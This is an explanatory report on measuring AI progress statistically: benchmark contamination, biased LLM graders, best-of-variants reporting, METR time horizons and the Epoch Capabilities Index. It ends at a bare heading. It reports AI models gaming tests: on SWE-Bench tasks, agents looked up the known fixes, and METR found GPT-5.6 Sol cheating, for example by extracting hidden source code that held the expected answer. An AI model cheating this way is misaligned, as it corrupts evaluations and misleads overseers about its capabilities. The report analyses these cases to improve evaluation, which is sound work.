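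Cursor then removed the repositories' history and blocked most internet access. Opus 4.8's score on SWE-Bench Pro fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent, and that of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7 to 54.0 percent. Claude Opus 4.6, an older version, lost less than a point. The results on a related benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual, show how these restrictions change a measured gain. All three versions in the table ran at their highest effort setting.

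| Version | Normal access | Restricted access | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 84.8% | 80.5% | 4.3 |
| Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| Gain from 4.6 to 4.8, in points | 14.8 | 6.0 | |

The newest version appears to have gained almost 15 points in two releases with normal access, but the gain is 6 with restricted access. The GPT models in the study generally lost less when access was restricted, and their losses didn't grow in the same way from version to version.

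On SWE-Bench Pro, successful attempts in which Opus 4.8 looked up the fix made up about 55 points of its score, but restricting access lowered the score by only 14 points. The model could evidently solve most of those tasks without looking up the fix. Part of the 14-point drop may come from losing legitimate help, such as online documentation.

Cursor has a reason to criticise public benchmarks, because it promotes its own private one and sells a model that competes with Opus. The result is somewhat more credible because Cursor's own model had the largest drop on SWE-Bench Pro. Jain gives no error bars and says the drops depend on the prompt. The test environments also predated a repair in which SWE-bench's maintainers removed later fixes from the repositories' history, so current environments should leak less.

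The best independent evidence concerns medical questions, not code. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that search the web before they answer. The researchers, from Nanyang Technological University and Alibaba, mainly tested Alibaba's own agent. On MedMCQA, an old and widely copied set of exam questions, the agent came across the answer to nearly a quarter of the questions. The team estimates that leaked answers inflated scores by up to 4 percent across six benchmarks. The team's AI detector missed about one leak in six on the dataset where people had checked every case.

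This study also shows why switching off the internet is a crude way to measure inflation. Web search raised the agent's MedMCQA score from 72.5 to 87.3 percent, several times more than any inflation that Wang and colleagues attribute to leaked answers. Most of the gain presumably came from looking up medical facts, which such an agent is meant to do. Testers can instead block the known sources of answers and read the transcripts to find any others the agent used. They then have to decide how to score an attempt that found the answer, as METR does when it estimates progress.

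### When the grader is a language model

Many tasks, such as writing a summary or refusing a dangerous request, have no test or answer key, so testers often use a language model to grade the results. An AI grader can be biased, for example towards long or confident answers, and different AI graders can give the same answer different grades.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured grader bias on multiple-choice questions, where the answer key shows whether the grader is right. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, the small open model Gemma 3 12B scored 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B by the answer key. The grader, Mistral Large, scored Gemma 12.7 points lower than Qwen, with a 95 percent interval for the difference from −17.3 to −7.9. Mistral Large could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, with s − f at only 0.09 for Gemma, compared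 with 0.38 for Qwen.

If s and f are known, a tester can turn the formula for the observed score round:

true score = (observed score − f) / (s − f)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, which has long been used in medical statistics to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The tester estimates s and f from a calibration set, a sample of answers that people have also graded. When Fiedler used the same values of s and f for every version in the biology example, the estimate got worse, moving from −12.7 to −33.0 points, because dividing by a small s − f magnifies any mismatch between the models. Using separate values for each model removed the false certainty but gave an interval from −64 to +53 points, which is too wide to be useful.

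Prediction-powered inference is a more robust correction. People grade a random sample of the answers, and the tester calculates

corrected score = human score on the sample + λ × (AI score on all answers − AI score on the sample)

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the AI grader agrees more closely with people. Suppose an AI grader passes 70 percent of 1,000 answers. On a random sample of 100, it passes 68 percent and people pass 60 percent. With λ at 1, the corrected score is 60 + (70 − 68), or 62 percent. If the grader is useless, λ goes to 0 and the corrected score is the human score, 60 percent. In the biology example, no formula fully corrected the poor grader's errors. This method correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points, with an interval of 5.9 to 23.7 that missed the true lead of 4.8.

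*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* argues that high agreement with people does not make an AI grader reliable, though testers often cite it as a defence. In its simulations of right-or-wrong grading, a strongly biased grader with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give) still produced a false significant difference about 37 percent of the time, instead of the intended 5 percent. On five-point scales, the risk was highest at agreement levels of 0.80 to 0.90, which researchers conventionally call almost perfect. This is probably because a consistent grader adds little random noise, so even a small bias towards one version produces a significant difference.

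In the paper's constructed example, which resembles a comparison between two versions, a developer changes an AI feature to write more plainly. The change improves quality by 1.5 points on a 25-point scale but shortens the answers. The AI grader gives longer answers higher scores, so its grades on 60 test cases show essentially no difference (−0.08 points). With human grades for only 15 cases under each condition, prediction-powered inference estimates the improvement at 1.43 points, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32.

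The accompanying software, evalstats, refuses to make this correction with fewer than 15 human grades per version, and the paper recommends at least 30. People have to grade both versions' answers to the same randomly chosen questions. Those answers must also play no part in improving the grader's prompt, or its errors will look smaller than they are. The value of the AI grades then depends on their squared correlation with the human ones, ρ²:

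equivalent number of human grades = H / (1 − ρ² × (1 − H/N))

If people grade H = 50 answers, the AI grades N = 1,000 and ρ² is 0.6, the result is about as precise as 116 human grades. Raising N to a million would increase that only to 125. Once N is large, improving precision further requires more human grades or a better grader.

### Differences between AI graders

Even without human grades, a tester can find out how much the result depends on the choice of grader. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, treats each AI grader's strictness as a source of variance. A simplified version of the formula is

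variance of the score = item variance/N + grader variance/M + item-by-grader variance/(N × M)

N is the number of items (here, answers to grade) and M is the number of graders. The middle term doesn't contain N, so adding items can't reduce it, and the usual standard error omits it. In two applications, one on the safety of AI answers and one on political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70 percent smaller than the corrected ones, so corrected intervals would be roughly two to three times as wide.

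For the safety application, three AI graders judged 141 answers to prompts from AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, which also funded the work. Differences in the graders' overall strictness accounted for 43.8 percent of the variance, disagreements about particular answers for 16.7 percent, and differences in how they responded to the wording of their instructions for 12.4 percent. By these figures, collecting more answers would narrow the interval by at most about a quarter, no matter how many were added.

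More data can make the usual confidence interval less trustworthy, because the interval narrows around one grader's results. Using votes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, Messing measured how often intervals from a single grader and prompt contained the average over three graders and five prompts. Coverage was reasonable at 100 comparisons but fell to 78 percent at 2,000.

Messing recommends a small pilot with several graders and several wordings of their instructions to find out where the variance comes from before spending the main budget. On the safety benchmark, the pilot's results implied that three graders with three wordings each would cut the standard error by 49 percent, at nine times the cost of one grader with one wording. Adding two more wordings and eight repetitions would cut it by only another 5 percent at 120 times the cost.

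These figures are for single scores. If the same grader marks both versions, its general strictness largely cancels out of the gain, but any bias toward one version remains. Messing's method doesn't yet measure that bias. Averaging over several graders can't remove a bias they all share, such as a preference for long answers. Human grades on a random sample of both versions' answers are therefore more useful for comparing versions than a second or third AI grader, though extra AI graders are a useful check.

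### Reporting the best of several variants

A fair test with perfect grading can still mislead if the developer runs it many times and publishes only the best result. Suppose a developer has K variants of a new version, all equally good. The highest of their scores exceeds the true value on average by

expected excess = standard error × expected maximum of K draws from a standard bell curve

The expected maximum of ten draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.54. If ten equally good variants are each measured with a standard error of 2 points, the highest score will therefore be about 3.1 points too high on average.

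| Variants tested | Expected excess with a standard error of 2 points |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 points |
| 5 | 2.3 points |
| 10 | 3.1 points |
| 27 | 4.0 points |
| 100 | 5.0 points |

These figures assume that the variants' errors are independent. If the variants all answer the same questions, their errors are positively correlated and the excess is smaller. With a correlation of 0.5, the best score of ten would be about 2.2 points too high.

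In practice, variants also differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead reflects a true difference. If the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 1 point and the standard error is still 2, the best of ten will score about 3.4 points above the average variant, but only a fifth of that lead, 0.7 points, comes from higher true quality.

Chatbot Arena became the best-known case of selective reporting. Its users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and the site turns the votes into ratings. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined about two million of these contests and found that the site's operators let a few large developers test many variants privately and withhold the scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 private variants in a single month before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers disclose that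 they work at Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard.

Messing used real votes to estimate how much the best of 27 equally good variants would gain by luck alone. The gain was about 45 rating points if each variant received around 160 votes, but only about 10 points with 3,464 votes each, the median number when a model joins the public leaderboard. A 10-point lead means winning about 51 percent of contests, so luck probably explains little of a large lead for a model with thousands of votes.

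Selection can also find the variant that best suits the site's voters, a real advantage on that site but not necessarily elsewhere. Singh and colleagues tested how far a model can adapt to the site by training one on different mixtures of data. When they raised the share of Arena data from 0 to 70 percent, the model's win rate on a test built from similar questions rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. Private testing gives developers more of this data. Singh and colleagues accept that private testing has legitimate uses, such as trying out unfinished models anonymously, but they want the site's operators to publish every score permanently and limit the number of variants, for example to three per developer at a time.

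### Confirming the winner

The cleanest remedy is held-out confirmation, in which the developer picks the winning variant on one set of questions and reports only its score on a fresh set. That score is right on average, however many variants the developer tested. Rerunning the winner on the old questions is less effective because it replaces the lucky runs but keeps any questions that happened to suit the winner.

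If the developer dislikes the score on the held-out questions, chooses another variant and tests it on the same questions, those questions have become part of the selection and no longer provide an independent check. The held-out set also has to be large enough to detect the expected gain, which is difficult on a benchmark with only a hundred tasks.

If there are no fresh questions, the developer can make the significance test stricter to allow for the number of variants. The Šidák correction is slightly less strict than the Bonferroni correction:

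threshold for each comparison = 1 − (1 − 0.05)^(1/K)

For ten variants, the Šidák correction sets the significance threshold for each comparison at 0.51 percent, compared with Bonferroni's 0.50. Both are stricter than necessary when the variants answer the same questions and tend to succeed and fail together. The Romano-Wolf procedure accounts for this by resampling the data to estimate how large the biggest lead would be if no variant were really better. A variant counts as better only if its lead is large compared with that estimate. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* recommends this procedure for tests with at least 30 questions.

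The paper also shows that a small test is a poor way to compare many candidates. Eight prompts for sorting customer-support messages had known results on 120 messages. A developer who tried them on 20 random messages and chose the highest scorer would pick an inferior prompt 43 percent of the time. With proper corrections, 20 messages were almost never enough to rule out any prompt, while 80 ruled out the worst one 97 percent of the time.

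A stricter threshold guards against announcing a gain that doesn't exist, but it doesn't change the winner's measured gain, which is still too high on average. Correcting that requires fresh data or an estimate that pulls the winner's score towards the variants' average. Outsiders can't apply the right threshold unless they know how many variants the developer tried. A lead of 1.96 standard errors is significant for one variant, but the Šidák correction requires about 3.1 for the best of 27.

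## Estimating progress across many versions: time horizons and capability indices

No single benchmark can compare all the versions of a model released over several years, because old versions fail nearly every question on a new benchmark and new versions pass nearly every question on an old one. Tracking progress over that long requires a scale that covers both. METR built one from how long tasks take people, and Epoch AI built another from the results of many benchmarks.

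### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR's current test, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. METR pays experienced professionals to do most of the tasks as fast as they can, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, an average on a logarithmic scale. Where nobody has produced a reliable time, an expert estimates one.

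A model then attempts each task several times, usually six or eight, and each attempt either passes or fails. METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the task's length in human time, h is the model's 50 percent time horizon, and β is the slope, which controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is one half for any slope. METR fits each model separately, choosing the h and β that make that model's results most probable. It groups related tasks into families and weights each task in proportion to 1/√(family size), so a family of 16 has the same total weight as four unrelated tasks.

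Solving the formula for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

horizon at success rate p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For 80 percent, the bracket is 1/4. A model with a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours could therefore have very different 80 percent horizons:

| Slope β | 80 percent horizon | Success on 8-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 24 minutes | 40% |
| 1 | 1 hour | 33% |
| 2 | 2 hours | 20% |

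The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model can work unattended. A model with a 2-hour horizon may pass some 2-hour tasks every time and fail others every time, rather than having a 50% chance on each. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest.

METR calculates the confidence interval with a three-level bootstrap. It draws task families at random with replacement, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task, and refits the curve. After many repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the estimated horizons form the interval. The interval therefore applies to a wider population of tasks, from which these are treated as a sample.

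### Why overlapping intervals don't settle which model is better

In January 2026, when it enlarged the test from 170 to 228 tasks, METR (2026) published new estimates alongside the old ones. These are in minutes, with 95 percent intervals in brackets:

| Model | 170 tasks | 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
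| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

The intervals for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 overlap almost completely. The blog post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* uses such overlaps to argue that the test can't distinguish between models whose abilities obviously differ, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

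Checking whether confidence intervals overlap is a poor way to test for a difference between two models, even when their results are independent. Two 95 percent intervals of equal width stop overlapping only when the estimates are 3.9 standard errors apart, but the difference is already significant at 2.8. METR's results are also far from independent, because all the models attempt the same tasks. If the long tasks were unusually hard, both models' horizons would be lower but their ratio would be much the same, as in a paired comparison.

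We therefore need an interval for the ratio of the two time horizons, which is 320/214, or about 1.5. Converting the published intervals to a logarithmic scale gives standard errors of about 0.36 and 0.37. If the two errors were independent, the interval for the ratio would run from 0.54 to 4.1. If their correlation were 0.9, it would run from 1.08 to 2.06. Opus 4.5 would be significantly better at any correlation above about 0.84. METR resamples the tasks separately for each model, so the correlation can't be calculated from its published intervals. But the raw data are public, so anyone can estimate the interval for the ratio by repeatedly resampling the tasks, using the same sample for both models, and recording the ratio each time.

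METR checked its new testing software against the old by comparing o3's results on the old tasks. The model had a time horizon of 94 minutes (49 to 171) with the old software and 78 minutes (39 to 150) with the new. These intervals overlap almost entirely, yet o3 did significantly better with the old software when the results were compared task by task.

The ratio still depends on the set of tasks. Opus 4.5's horizon was 2.1 times GPT-5's on the original 170 tasks, but 1.5 times on the new set. Comparing GPT-5's old estimate with Opus 4.5's new one would give 2.3, which is higher than the ratio on either set.

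### Too few long tasks

To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model usually passes and tasks that it usually fails. It has almost no tasks left that the strongest models usually fail. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take a person 8 hours or more, and none takes over 30 hours. In January, METR had human completion times for only 5 of those 31. It warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

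Claude Opus 4.6 came close to that limit in February 2026, with an estimate of about 12 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, gives the interval as 5.3 to 66 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) and advises against taking the estimate literally. In *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), Timothy Lee quotes Cotra's colleague David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it".

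The choice of statistical model also matters more with so little data at the top. METR (2026) explained in March that its software had included a penalty on steep slopes, which made every fitted curve too shallow. Removing the penalty cut the 50 percent horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent.

Another weakness of the logistic curve is that it predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there make the whole curve shallower and raise the 50 percent horizon. In one test, METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. Although the results were now strictly better, the model's 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80 percent horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 35 percent and raised their 80 percent horizons by up to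 100 percent.

Task lengths are uncertain as well. METR found that about 80 percent of individual human times fall within a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80 percent of staff estimates within a factor of 4. These errors make the longest tasks look longer than they are, because a task is more likely to rank among the longest if its length was overestimated. Correcting for this could lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25 to 40 percent, though METR considers the correction very uncertain.

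A few tasks can have an equally large effect. Without the tasks METR has made public, Opus 4.6's horizon drops from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model did very well on a few public machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained the model on those tasks, and METR attributes the drop to the small number of long tasks. Nearly all these alternative estimates fall within the published interval, and METR still regards the choice of tasks as the largest source of error.

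The blog post *How to game the METR plot* had raised a similar concern about 2025, when the leading models had horizons of 1 to 4 hours. METR's original test had only 14 tasks of that length, on publicly known topics, so a developer could improve its result by training on those topics, perhaps without meaning to. A commenter replied that the noise was real but the exponential trend was hard to dispute. In a comment on another critique, *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the METR paper's authors explained that the team had made the fewest tasks that would give acceptable error bars. That was sensible for measuring a trend over six years, but it left little precision for comparing neighbouring models.

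### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, the scoring of cheating mattered more than all these choices together. METR detected cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol more often than by any other public model it had tested in the same scaffold. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the 50 percent horizon in three ways:

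| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50 percent horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting the attempts as failures probably understates what the model can do, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes credits it with work it didn't do. Leaving them out removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, which is why that interval is so wide. The highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of at least 24, or 4.6 doublings. Bootstrapping doesn't capture this uncertainty, because it resamples attempts that are already scored.

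METR considers none of the three figures robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly more capable than the best existing models.

METR has since looked for evidence elsewhere. In September, it tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model quickly (METR, 2026). In November, METR published a wider update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The full title includes the claim that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

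### How the fitted period changes the trend

To estimate a trend, METR plots the horizons of leading models against their release dates and fits a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

log₂(horizon) = a + b × release date

The slope b is the number of doublings per unit of time, so the doubling time is 1/b. METR's January table has three such fits, which differ mainly in their starting year. The last column below applies each one to a model with Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes.

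| Models released since | Doubling time | Growth per year | Horizon one year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6 times | 19 hours |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9 times | 37 hours |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 17 times | 93 hours |

METR gives an interval of 107 to 161 days for the fit since 2023 but none for the fit since 2024, which is the least certain of the three. The uncertainty of a fitted slope follows from

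standard error of b = s / √(sum of (xᵢ − x̄)²)

where xᵢ are the release dates, x̄ is their average, and s is the typical distance of the models from the line. Dates far from the average count most, so a short period gives an uncertain slope. Suppose that horizons double every 91 days, that models typically lie half a doubling from the line, and that a new one appears every three months. Nine models over two years would give a 95 percent interval of about 79 to 108 days. Five models over one year would give about 61 to 183 days.

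This formula assumes that the models' errors are independent, but they are correlated because changing the tasks moves many horizons at once. When METR enlarged the test, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 percent. The estimated doubling time since 2024 shortened from 109 to 89 days, although the models were the same or nearly the same. An interval for the trend should therefore come from repeatedly drawing a set of tasks, re-estimating every model's horizon on that set, and refitting the trend line.

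To test whether progress has sped up, an analyst can add a bend to the line:

log₂(horizon) = a + b × date + c × (time since the break date, or 0 before it)

If c is significantly above zero, growth was faster after the break. The usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors is valid only if the analyst chose the break date without looking at the results. Trying ten dates and keeping the most striking one raises the risk of a false finding, just as comparing many models does. Tests at neighbouring dates use mostly the same data, so the risk is lower than the 40 percent that ten independent tests would give, but still well above 5 percent.

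The remedy is to include the search in the test. The analyst simulates many data sets with the real release dates, the same scatter and a constant rate of progress, then searches each one for its best break. The acceleration counts as significant only if it is larger than the best break found in 95 percent of the simulations.

New models provide a cleaner test because nobody could have used them to choose the date. The blog post *METR Time Horizons* notes that METR's original report had already suggested faster growth from 2024, with a doubling every 3 to 5 months, but from only six data points. Opus 4.6 was one of the first models that could be used to test this. Cotra puts the horizon of Opus 4.5 at about 5 hours and the time between the two releases at two and a half months. The slowest trend in the table predicts 6.5 hours for Opus 4.6, and the fastest predicts about 9. The Opus 4.6 estimate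 of 12 hours favours the fastest trend, but its interval of 5.3 to 66 hours includes both predictions.

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* makes the broader claim that several growth curves fit the data about equally well. METR has responded to such doubts by arguing that an exponential fits much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a finite date. But its comparison only includes models up to March 2025, before the models whose results suggest the fastest growth.

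Fithian (2026) raises a more basic problem in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Equal ratios of human time may not be equal steps in difficulty for a model. Fithian reanalysed the 228 tasks with 26 models and estimated from the data how difficulty rises with human time. It hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models from early 2024 such as GPT-4o still had horizons of about 5 minutes, so part of the fast growth since then may come from models moving through this easier range.

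### How the Epoch Capabilities Index links benchmarks

Fithian's analysis uses item response theory, the method behind some shortened benchmarks. Epoch AI applies it to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines published scores from many benchmarks with a formula of this kind:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The software estimates all these values together from every available pairing of model and benchmark.

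Models that share no benchmark can still be compared through other models whose benchmarks overlap with theirs. Suppose α is 1 for every benchmark, and an old model scores 27 percent on benchmark B while a new one scores 73 percent. These scores are −1 and +1 on the log-odds scale, so the new model is 2 units more capable. If the new model scores 12 percent on a harder benchmark C, which is −2, we can estimate without running the old model on C that it should be at −4 there and score about 2 percent.

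The formula fixes only differences between models, so the zero and the size of a unit can be chosen freely. Epoch AI sets them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. A given gap in points corresponds to a fixed change in log-odds on any one benchmark. Because the zero is arbitrary, a model with 150 points is not 15 percent more capable than one with 130.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives a rule of thumb that about 5 ECI points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80 percent horizon. Epoch AI's recent trend of 14 points a year would then mean a doubling every 130 days, almost exactly METR's figure for the period since 2023. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the conversion comes from models that METR had already measured.

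One number also hides differences between fields. Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports these scores for Epoch AI:

| Model | ECI | Software engineering only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 167 |

Astra leads overall, helped by a record 170 in mathematics, but a company choosing a model for programming would prefer Fable.

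Epoch AI estimates the index's uncertainty with a bootstrap, refitting the formula to resampled benchmark results, so the width of the interval reflects which benchmarks were available. It doesn't account for errors that affect many results in the same direction, such as memorised answers or a developer's use of its own best scaffold. As with time horizons, an interval for the gap between two models has to be calculated from the gap in each bootstrap repetition, not from the overlap of their separate intervals.

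### What an acceleration in the index assumes

Epoch AI has reported that the best ECI score rose about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before. That result depends on the scale, because the logistic formula defines which steps count as equal. Another formula could rank every model in the same order but stretch or compress the upper part of the scale, which would make the acceleration larger or make it disappear. METR's scale at least has a unit that is meaningful on its own, the length of a task, although Fithian's results suggest that the doublings aren't all equally hard for models.

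The estimated acceleration also depends on how old and new benchmarks are linked. Scores near 0 or 100 percent add little information, so a few scores near the middle of the range largely determine the link. Faulty tasks can distort it. If they cap a benchmark at 84 percent, the formula treats the missing 16 points as a lack of capability, and the strongest models look closer together than they are. If reasoning models, which arrived in late 2024, improved most in mathematics and coding, an index with many benchmarks in those fields will show a larger acceleration than one with few. As before, it also matters whether the test accounted for the search that found the break date.

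In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined Anthropic's progress from the inside. The company's own benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR's broader judgment about capabilities on well-defined tasks was "close to double", with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3.

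The interval excludes 1, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the acceleration. But the ratio depends as much on speed in the earlier period as in the later one, and METR warns that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Naam adds that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the leading models.

The choice of models matters too. An earlier estimate by Anthropic was 1.7, and METR's is higher because it includes models that Anthropic hadn't yet released. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone could also fit a single jump by Claude Mythos, with the rate of progress otherwise unchanged. He argues that the internal models rule this out. They add evidence, but only if the analysis treats both periods alike. Suppose progress is a steady 15 points a year, and an analyst dates the old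 models by their release and the newest by an internal test two months before release. The newest model's score is then 2.5 points too high for its date, which over one year would look like a 17 percent acceleration.

Outsiders can't check how much such choices matter here, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. OpenAI's figures don't settle whether the whole industry has sped up. According to the news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 points a year on Epoch AI's version since late 2024. The difference is small, and the two figures come from different versions of the index and different periods.

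### Benchmark trends and real work

Naam's main objection is that both scales overstate what models can do in practice. He estimates that models succeed 80 percent of the time on real research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from the ECI are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Some of that gap comes from the extrapolation, but even the longest 80 percent horizon on METR's chart, about 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, is 15 times OpenAI's figure.

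METR anticipated part of this when describing its tasks. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The people timed on them know little about the surrounding project, so an expert who knows it may finish the same work much faster. METR has also found that models do worse on messier tasks. In a note on the method's limits, one of the main authors at METR (2026) wrote that many people overstate the precision of the horizons and draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't fully support.

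Even among benchmarks, the length of the horizon depends heavily on the tasks. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applied METR's approach to a set of unusual machine-learning problems. GPT-5's horizon was 14.5 hours, about four times METR's estimate, and GPT-4's was 24 minutes, about seven times METR's estimate. The doubling time was 4.8 months (3.8 to 5.8), or about 146 days, which was much closer to METR's results. The growth rate seems to vary less across kinds of task than the horizon does.

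Naam disputes the growth rate as well, because OpenAI's 80 percent horizon on real work rose far more slowly from June to October than forecasts implied. The slope may explain much of this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that from March to October, its agents' success rose from 23 to 46 percent on research tasks of 2 to 4 hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of 4 to 8 hours. Taking the middle of each range and running METR's curve through the two points gives these rough estimates:

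| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Slope β | 1.0 | 0.66 |
| 50 percent horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80 percent horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50 percent horizon doubled about every five months, much as it does on benchmarks, while the 80 percent horizon hardly moved because the curve became shallower. The models improved most on long tasks and remained unreliable on short ones. Two data points per month are weak evidence, and the 80 percent horizons lie far outside the range of the data. OpenAI also cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved. If they now assign harder tasks, these figures understate the progress.

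The blog post that questions METR's growth curve also argues that METR overstates 80 percent horizons roughly tenfold, because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty and the hard ones lower success more than the easy ones raise it. This effect is real, but METR fits its curve to easy and hard tasks together, which already makes the curve shallower and lowers the 80 percent horizon. When METR tried other methods on Opus 4.6, including a simple rolling average of success on tasks of similar length, the 80 percent horizons differed by a factor of about 2, which is hard to reconcile with a tenfold error, at least on METR's own tasks.

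A high ECI score also does not guarantee that a model can do real work well. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own operations. None, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee.

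## What a report must disclose for others to check a claimed gain

Almost every correction described so far requires the data behind the two scores. Unless the tester publishes it, outsiders can't match answers question by question, separate the two sources of noise, or allow for unannounced variants. How much data they need depends on what they want to check.

### Recomputing, rerunning and testing on new questions

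Recomputing a gain means repeating the calculation from the tester's own records. It requires each version's result on each question in each run, and a description of the method. It takes little computing because nobody has to run a model. The answer should match the published one exactly, apart from tiny differences if the method uses random draws, as the bootstrap does. Any larger mismatch means the calculation or the records contain a mistake, since chance can't cause one.

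If another tester reruns both versions on the same questions in the same setup, the gain will differ somewhat because of run noise. In the 200-question example, where version 2 leads by 5 points after five runs each, run noise gives the gain a standard error of 1.3 points. The difference between the original gain and the rerun's gain then has a standard error of 1.3 × √2, or 1.9 points. If nothing has changed, the rerun's gain will be within 3.7 points of the original 95 percent of the time. A larger difference suggests that the setup, the grader or one of the models changed.

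Rerunning the same questions can't show whether a model memorised the answers, because memorisation would raise the score just as much the second time. Checking for it requires new questions of the same kind. The standard error of the gain on each set of questions is then 1.8 points, so the two gains can differ by about 5 points by chance.

| Check | What it requires | Gains compatible with an original 5.0 | What a failure suggests |
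|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputing | Results for each question and run, and the method | 5.0 | A mistake in the calculation or records |
| Rerunning | Both versions, the questions, the setup and the grader | 1.3 to 8.7 | A difference in setup, grader or model |
| New questions | Both versions, the setup, the grader and a description of how to make such questions | 0.0 to 10.0 | Original questions that favoured version 2, or new ones of a different kind |

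A second test that isn't significant doesn't by itself refute a claimed gain. Even if the true gain is exactly 5 points, a second test of this size will miss significance about one time in five. The two results conflict only if the measured gains differ by more than chance allows. If the new questions give a gain of only 1.0 point, for example, that is 4.0 points below the original, or about 1.6 standard errors, so the results don't contradict each other. Their average is 3.0 points, with an interval from 0.5 to 5.5.

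Averaging the original and new results is fair only if the developer would have published the original whatever it was. If the developer published it because the score was high, the original is probably too high, and the new result alone is the better estimate.

### The minimum record

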